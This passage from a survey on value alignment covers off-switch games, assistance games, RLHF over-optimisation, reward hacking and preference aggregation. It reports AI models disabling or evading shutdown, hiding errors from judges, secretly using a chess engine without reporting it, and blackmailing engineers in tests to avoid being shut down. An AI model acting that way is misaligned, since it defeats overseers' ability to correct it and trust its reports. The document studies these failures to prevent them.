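They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it finds the reward that best explains that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under that reward. A robot with the right features should nearly always choose the same action. If it often chooses a different one, its features are probably inadequate, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

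This check relies on a robot that picks the single best-fitting reward. That robot also behaves the same even if it assumes the wrong β, while one that uses the full posterior may not. A simpler method can therefore be safer than one that is optimal when every assumption holds. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, though they expect robots should eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow.

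### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that an off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, which is when the reassuring theorems stop applying. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and can advise the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot treats the possible values as 2 and 54.

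The faulty robot is uncertain about the reward, but both values it considers possible are above 1, so nothing the person does can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the risky action is truly worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No other case can earn more than 2 points, so the average is negative whatever the person advises. An off switch doesn't help, because the robot's beliefs give it no reason to obey the switch.

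Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This earns 1 point when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the command, it will take that route.

Rewarding the robot for being shut down causes a different problem, since even a robot that works properly may then seek shutdown instead of doing its job. The designers could instead make the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the robot would have expected from continuing. The robot would then leave the switch alone if disabling it reduced its reward at all, but would disable it for even a tiny gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

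Checks like the one Milli and colleagues propose help only with the kinds of error they can detect. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on all the robot's beliefs. He calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". His examples show that a robot can be uncertain about its reward and still be impossible to correct, though they don't show how likely such errors are.

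### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot benefits from deferring only because it can learn something from the person's decision. Once it expects to learn nothing more from the person, it has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide.

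Suppose the robot in the example above can learn the true value of U through an inspection that lowers its score by 0.5 points. Disabling the switch and inspecting is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 points. Deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time is worth 7 − 1.3 = 5.7 points, so the robot disables the switch.

If the robot's beliefs are sound, the option that is better for the robot is also better for the owner. But a robot whose candidate rewards are all wrong can become just as confident. The arm without a feature for the laptop, for example, became 99.8% sure of a mistaken conclusion after only three pushes. With payoffs of +10 and −20, a robot that sure of its plan would defer only to a judge who erred less than about 0.4% of the time.

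A robot can have an incentive to let a person switch it off even when it knows exactly what the person values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that a floor is about to give way. A robot that allows for this can still learn something from being stopped. It also has reason to keep paying attention to the person if their wishes change from day to day.

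### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines assistance games, which it calls CIRL games. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The game consists of a Markov decision process in which both players choose actions, together with a prior, known to both players, over the possible reward functions.

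The robot's goal is to earn reward for the person, so if it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it fetches them coffee rather than trying to get coffee for itself. The person also benefits when the robot understands what they want, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though nobody programs either as a separate goal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if the robot weren't there.

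The paper illustrates the difference with office supplies. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. From that choice, the robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 point, the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 points and gains 3.2 from the robot's better choice.

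The robot should then adjust its interpretation. If it knows that the person is teaching, it can infer from two paperclips that θ is above about 0.55, since someone teaching with a lower θ would have made one of each. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses models from cognitive science to describe how the person chooses actions to inform the robot and how the robot interprets those actions as teaching.

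Planning for two players who hold different information is usually far harder than planning for one. Here the person's only extra information is the reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent planning problem. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over rewards. This problem can still be very hard, because the planner has to consider how every action might change that posterior.

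### What happens if the person isn't teaching

A robot that assumes a person is teaching it may read a message into an action that wasn't meant to teach it anything. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where the person and the robot share a reward, wrongly assuming that the person isn't teaching is safer than wrongly assuming that they are.

Suppose a person acts as if alone, and a robot correctly assumes this. If the person starts to teach, the result can only improve, because the person now chooses whatever works best with that robot. But if the person carries on as before and the robot starts to expect teaching, the result can only get worse, because the robot was already making the best use of that person's behaviour.

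*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) nevertheless argues for expecting it. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2.

Someone who wants A places a block at the side, but someone who wants B and ignores the robot's beliefs would do the same half the time. The robot's probability for A therefore rises only to 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because both first moves are perfectly rational for B. A person who wants A cannot get it whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

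A person who wanted B could avoid the confusion at no cost by always starting on top. A robot that expects this can conclude from a block at the side that the person wants A. The share of wrong shapes depends on both players:

| | Person doesn't teach | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't expect teaching | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects teaching | 40% | 0% |

If the person doesn't teach, a robot that expects teaching makes twice as many errors as one that doesn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac put more weight on control. Of the two robots, only the one that expects teaching lets a person obtain either shape regardless of its initial beliefs.

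In one round of reasoning, the robot works out how the person would act alone, how a naive robot would respond, and how the person would take that response into account. This provably gives the best possible pair of policies for the person and the robot when every goal has its own distinguishing action and taking that action sacrifices no reward. The calculation takes about as long as planning with a known goal. The office supplies example doesn't meet these conditions, because the person gives up some reward by making one of each. The proof also assumes that the person's choices are almost perfectly rational, and the method was not tested with people.

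### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The person and the robot may have to develop their signals while they interact. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds, in which the person's preference can change from one round to the next. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, the robot sees only that action and responds, and both then receive the same reward.

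With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give fast algorithms for both players that eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair chosen with hindsight. The shortfall from this level per round shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, or to T^(−1/2) if the players share a code in advance. The researchers also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

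The assistant can use any of a broad family of learning algorithms, but the person has to follow a particular one, which few people would do. That algorithm changes the person's policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what the person wants. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, which most of the robots discussed so far couldn't rely on seeing.

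### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. The assistant can't see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

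An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

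The simulated person had to resemble a real one. People completed 80% of a house in ten minutes on average. Models that only maximised reward completed 99% or more but predicted people's next actions poorly. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted their actions well but completed only 41%, because its small errors built up. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 75% and predicted actions nearly as well as the imitation model. Models of this kind also produced the best assistants.

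Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation, using the combined model as the simulated person:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

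AssistanceZero trained on a large set of house plans similar to those in the test, with a reward that exactly matched each plan. That advantage would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A household robot, for example, would need an equally good collection of the things people might want from it.

In the human study, 16 people each practised building a house and then built it four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed other wrong blocks on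 its own.

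## Learning from human feedback in language models

An assistant in an assistance game stays unsure about the reward while it acts, whereas developers of language models usually settle on a reward function before training the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they infer this function from people's judgements of a model's responses, then train the model to maximise it.

### From judgements to a trained model

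*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the process into three stages. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good responses written by people.

Judges then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the judge prefers it. The developers use many such judgements to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number. They look for the function r that maximises the average, over all the judgements, of

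log [1 / (1 + exp(r(rejected response) − r(preferred response)))]

This is the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1, gives to the judge's choice.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It maximises

average r(response) − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

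The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and τ (tau) sets the price of moving. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / τ)

### One estimate in place of a posterior

Under the Bayesian account, the judgements would give a posterior over many reward functions. Inverse reward design would also take into account which situations the designer had in mind. The usual pipeline omits both and optimises the single best-fitting reward model as if it were true. A score of 8 then counts the same whether the response is of a familiar kind or a kind no judge has seen.

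Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and incorrectly 39.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of its responses repeat a phrase over and over. A correct answer is truly worth 2 points, an incorrect one 0 and a repetitive one −5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives repetitive responses an 8, because the judges almost never saw them.

| Penalty τ | Correct answers | Repetition | Average score from reward model | Average true reward |
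|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.6% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 57% | 38% | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 8.0 | −5.0 |

With a strong penalty, training improves the answers. As the penalty weakens, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward collapses. Testing the reward model on new comparisons would hardly have revealed the fault. Only about one pair in 500 from the starting model includes a repetition, so the reward model could rank 99.8% of pairs correctly. Because training changes the language model's responses, it also changes which of the reward model's errors matter.

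### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

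They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

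Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise sooner. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, since it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

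Simple noise can't explain the falling curves. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy would then have a true reward about 2 points above average. Optimising the proxy would raise the true reward by less than the proxy score suggests, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that some of the errors must have a different form. Large errors confined to rare responses, like the one about repetition, would produce such a fall.

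Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

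√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The reasoning behind it is that comparisons help a developer pick out good responses from those the judges saw. When quality follows a bell curve, the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 12%. Once K is well above log M, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

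### When a correlation breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* offers a general explanation of reward hacking, along with a guarantee. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving or the starting language model's responses. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ (rho) with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

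The first condition excludes functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second means that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. This standard is much easier for a proxy to meet than the one Skalse and colleagues proposed.

In the paper's traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Cars on the highway sped up, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so this behaviour barely affected the correlation between speed and journey time.

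How far the correlation can be trusted depends on how far the new policy departs from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The formula measures each gain relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the base policy does it, averaged over everything the new policy does, minus 1. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25 standard deviations.

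The remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty on the square root of χ². When a rare behaviour becomes common, χ² grows much faster than the KL divergence used in the usual penalty. In the repetition example with τ = 1, the share of repetition rises from 0.1% to 38%, which adds about 2.3 to the KL divergence but about 145 to χ².

The new penalty also depends on which situations the policy reaches, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions taken in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. This difference between the penalties disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response but matters for agents that take many steps.

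The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between columns.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with new χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
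| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The new one was clearly better for glucose, but its lead for the language model was small compared with the variation between runs. The results also make both penalties look better than they would in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't measure outside a simulation. The last cell is empty because the "true" reward for the language model was itself a large reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

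### Judges who see only part of the work

A reward model can also be wrong even if it predicts human judgements perfectly, because the judges may not have seen everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a judge who compares examples of an agent's work but sees only a log of each. The judge forms a belief about what the agent did in each case and compares the average rewards those beliefs imply. If the developers assume that the judge saw everything, the reward model learns how good the work looks to the judge rather than how good it is.

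Suppose an agent tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points and leaves a message in the log. Failure is worth −5 points if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent has suppressed it. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The judge therefore estimates that an empty log is worth −1.2 points.

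| Policy | Average true reward | Average apparent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 0 | 2.4 |
| Don't install | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. A judge would rate the agent higher for showing errors only if the judge believed that more than 83% of empty logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent, compared with the best policy, increases both its apparent reward and the amount by which the judge overestimates its true reward. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent gives up true reward so that the judge underestimates it less. For example, an agent might produce long logs that the user doesn't want, because a suspicious judge would take a short log as a sign that it had done nothing.

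Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to fail when what happened fully determines the log. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the one that looks best must show at least one of them. The same problems affect methods that train directly on comparisons.

Developers who knew what the judge believed could correct for those beliefs, but not always completely. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors, so developers can learn only an average over the two settings from the judgements. The laundry chute with the loose flap left the same kind of ambiguity. In four simulated cases, the usual method never found the best policy, while a method that used the judge's true beliefs found it in three. One of those three successes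 was luck, because the judgements were also compatible with other answers.

Nobody has an account of what a judge would believe after reading each possible log. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in such an account do little harm when the judgements leave no ambiguity. Developers could also pay for a thorough inspection of some of the work and show the judges only part of the rest.

### Restoring uncertainty

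Developers can recover some of what the pipeline drops by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose ten reward models score the repetitive response. Eight give it 8 points and two give it −5. Researchers have combined such scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

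cautious score = −τ × log(average of exp(−score / τ))

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores but incurs a penalty for doing so. The same τ scales this penalty and the KL penalty, though each could have its own value. With a very large τ, the formula gives the average score, and as τ approaches 0, it gives the lowest score.

| Rule | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
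|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Lowest | −5 | −5 |
| Cautious score | −3.4 | 3.7 |
| Average minus variance/(2τ) | −9.6 | 3.9 |

With τ = 1 and the single reward model, training made 38% of responses repetitive. The ensemble's average would reduce this to about 4%, and the cautious score would reduce it to almost zero. The variance rule is exact when the scores follow a bell curve, but these scores don't, and at τ = 1 the rule gives a lower score than any model in the ensemble does.

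Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula, in which uncertainty raises a response's score, so designers have to add caution deliberately. The scores need a common zero before the lowest can serve as a worst-case estimate, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Worst-case planning for the robots in Lavaland has the same requirement.

Disagreement is useful only if it appears where the reward models are wrong. If all ten models learn from comparisons that contain no repetition, they may all give repetition 8 points, and then no rule for combining the scores will help. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensemble members shared errors. Most ensembles are also small, and with five models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. The training data makes uncertainty harder to estimate because a judge who is 51%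 sure and one who is 99% sure usually produce the same label. Asking judges how confident they are would preserve that information. The formula clarifies what the existing rules assume, but Hahami and colleagues present no experiments to show that a new rule works better.

### Inferring the reward from a trained model

The reward model may be wrong, and training may not have taught the language model to follow it exactly, so it would be useful to find out what the language model learned to pursue. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used inverse reinforcement learning to do this. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a response from before this training with one from after it, and assumed that the trained model preferred its own. From these pairs they inferred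 a posterior over rewards, each a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text.

The inferred reward was higher for the later response in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% with an 8-billion-parameter model. On a separate test with helpfulness as the reward, both figures were about 73%.

As a stronger test, Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to retrain the original 1-billion-parameter model. They had divided the pairs into five rounds and updated the posterior after each. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the retrained model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as with the classifier itself.

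The posterior was also useful for detecting misleading cues. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some responses, uncertainty about the reward separated those responses from the clean ones far better than the toxicity scores did.

Bou and colleagues emphasise how much the posterior narrows over the five rounds, but this is weaker evidence because a posterior normally narrows as data accumulates, even if every candidate reward is wrong. They acknowledge that weighted sums of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour, that they tested only small and medium-sized models, and that they used a classifier as the ground truth. They also knew which reward they were looking for and had a copy of the model from before the training. They show that this kind of inference can recover a usable substitute for a known reward. An auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained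 for has a harder task, and several rewards may fit the model's behaviour equally well.

### When the instruction is the proxy

A user writing an instruction is much like an engineer writing a reward function. The instruction fits the situations the user has in mind, but the model may be in a different one. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt said the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned it in its final report.

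Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which said that the judgements and decisions had to come from the model's own thinking. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid any tools. Astra read it at the start of each of five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game. Other wordings also had large effects:

| Change to the prompt | Runs with engine use |
|---|---|
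| None | 20 of 20 |
| Full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Definition reading "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition reading "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The last three rows are favourable cases, because Hoang tried 41 versions and gave the most promising ones a fresh test. Even so, chance can't explain a drop from 20 of 20 to 0 of 5.

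Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that a system needing such precise wording is dangerous. An experimenter can try many phrasings and see which works, but a user has to know in advance that the model will do what they meant.

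Both points are sound. The request could be ambiguous and the behaviour could still be reward hacking, because reward hacking doesn't depend on what the agent understood. If the tester wanted to know how well Astra itself could play, 19 wins by a chess engine were worthless. Whether Astra knew this matters for choosing a remedy. Its behaviour under the clearer prompts suggests that it was willing to follow the intended meaning even when that meant losing, and that the fault was mainly in how it interpreted the request.

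The model's interpretation was still poor. A tester who only wanted a win would have had little reason to mention the model's ability. An unsure agent could also have used the engine and said so, which would have let the tester discard the result.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every such failure. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of a boat race in which the aim was to complete laps but the points came from stepping on arrow tiles. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 on a hidden measure of intended performance when it wasn't told the aim, and 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a related model that reasons at greater length before acting, scored 48.4 without being told the aim, which is higher than the Instruct model scored in either condition.

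Good behaviour can also come from a misunderstanding. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's tests, a model appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that triggered the shutdown for an object to collect.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic found a similar gap between training and use in its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tool use. When the models acted as agents in fictional tests, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to fix this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.

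The researchers first trained on cases that closely resembled the tests, using about 10,000 examples in which an AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, which the researchers attribute to the reward model evaluating such situations poorly. When the responses also explained the values behind the decision, the misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%.

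In the most efficient data, which looked quite different from the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the explanations was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

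Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training on principles can work better than training on examples of good behaviour alone, and that using both seems to work best. An example of an AI declining to blackmail someone fits many rules, including a narrow one about stories of that kind. A stated reason excludes some of these rules, much as a robot can learn from a spoken explanation which feature a push was meant to correct. This is only one possible explanation of the results, because the advice data also differed from the other data in topic and style.

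Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolate the effect of background knowledge more directly. Before the final training on examples, they trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow. Two models trained on documents about different principles, then on identical examples, could end up with different values.

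## When people want different things

The methods described so far infer what one person wants, but the engineer who writes a robot's reward is rarely the person who lives with the robot. Dragan made this point in the abstract of a 2018 keynote talk for CIPPRS, a Canadian society for image processing and pattern recognition, arguing that a robot usually helps an end user and so should ultimately optimise what that user intends. Inverse reward design could recover Alice's true reward perfectly and still leave the robot with the wrong one for its user. If Alice would accept an hour of noise for a clean kitchen, the robot will make that noise even for a family that objects because they have a newborn baby.

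### How people drive and how they want to be driven

One obvious way to customise a robot is to let it watch its user. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether this works for self-driving cars. Fifteen students drove a simulated course. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulator drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that any of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery so that they wouldn't recognise the drive. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

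On average, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), without realising it. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. The style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, watching a recording of their own driving, complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

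Inverse reinforcement learning would go wrong here even with a perfect model of how the person drives, because demonstrations don't show how the person wants to be driven. Asking people whether they want the car to drive as they do wouldn't help either, since many would say yes and then find the car too aggressive. Having people compare driving styles from the passenger seat avoids both problems.

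The study was small, most participants were under 25, and the simulator didn't move. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in another task, people on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. But a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some people preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adapts to traffic.

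### One reward for many people

Developers of language models usually pool the judgements of many people and fit one reward model to all of them. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 point from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 40% lose 5. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But giving everyone A instead of B changes the average user's score by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points.

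More data can't correct this. If the minority lost only 0.5 points instead of 5, every comparison would come out the same, but A would be better on average by 0.4 points. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Mistakes help, as they do with a single person. If each user makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1, the majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward correctly favours B. But if the majority were 70% of users, A would win 51% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward would wrongly favour A despite its average effect of −0.8.

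### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. They prove that when context is hidden, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any ranking.

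*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across the pairwise comparisons, red collects 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on them would favour red, although three of the five people like blue best. If green weren't an option, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. A response's place in the ranking can therefore depend on which other responses the developers included.

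The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. In effect, it scores a response for each person by the share of other responses that the person likes less, then averages these scores across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This makes the advice slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who can't afford college without aid. In other cases it may be safer to give less weight to strong feelings, because a system that gave them full weight could cater to the people with the most extreme views.

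Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's differences resemble random noise that affects every response in the same way. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people much more than others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, limit how bad the result can be when each person makes Bradley-Terry errors. With values between 0 and 1, the average value of the best response is at most

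[(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))]²

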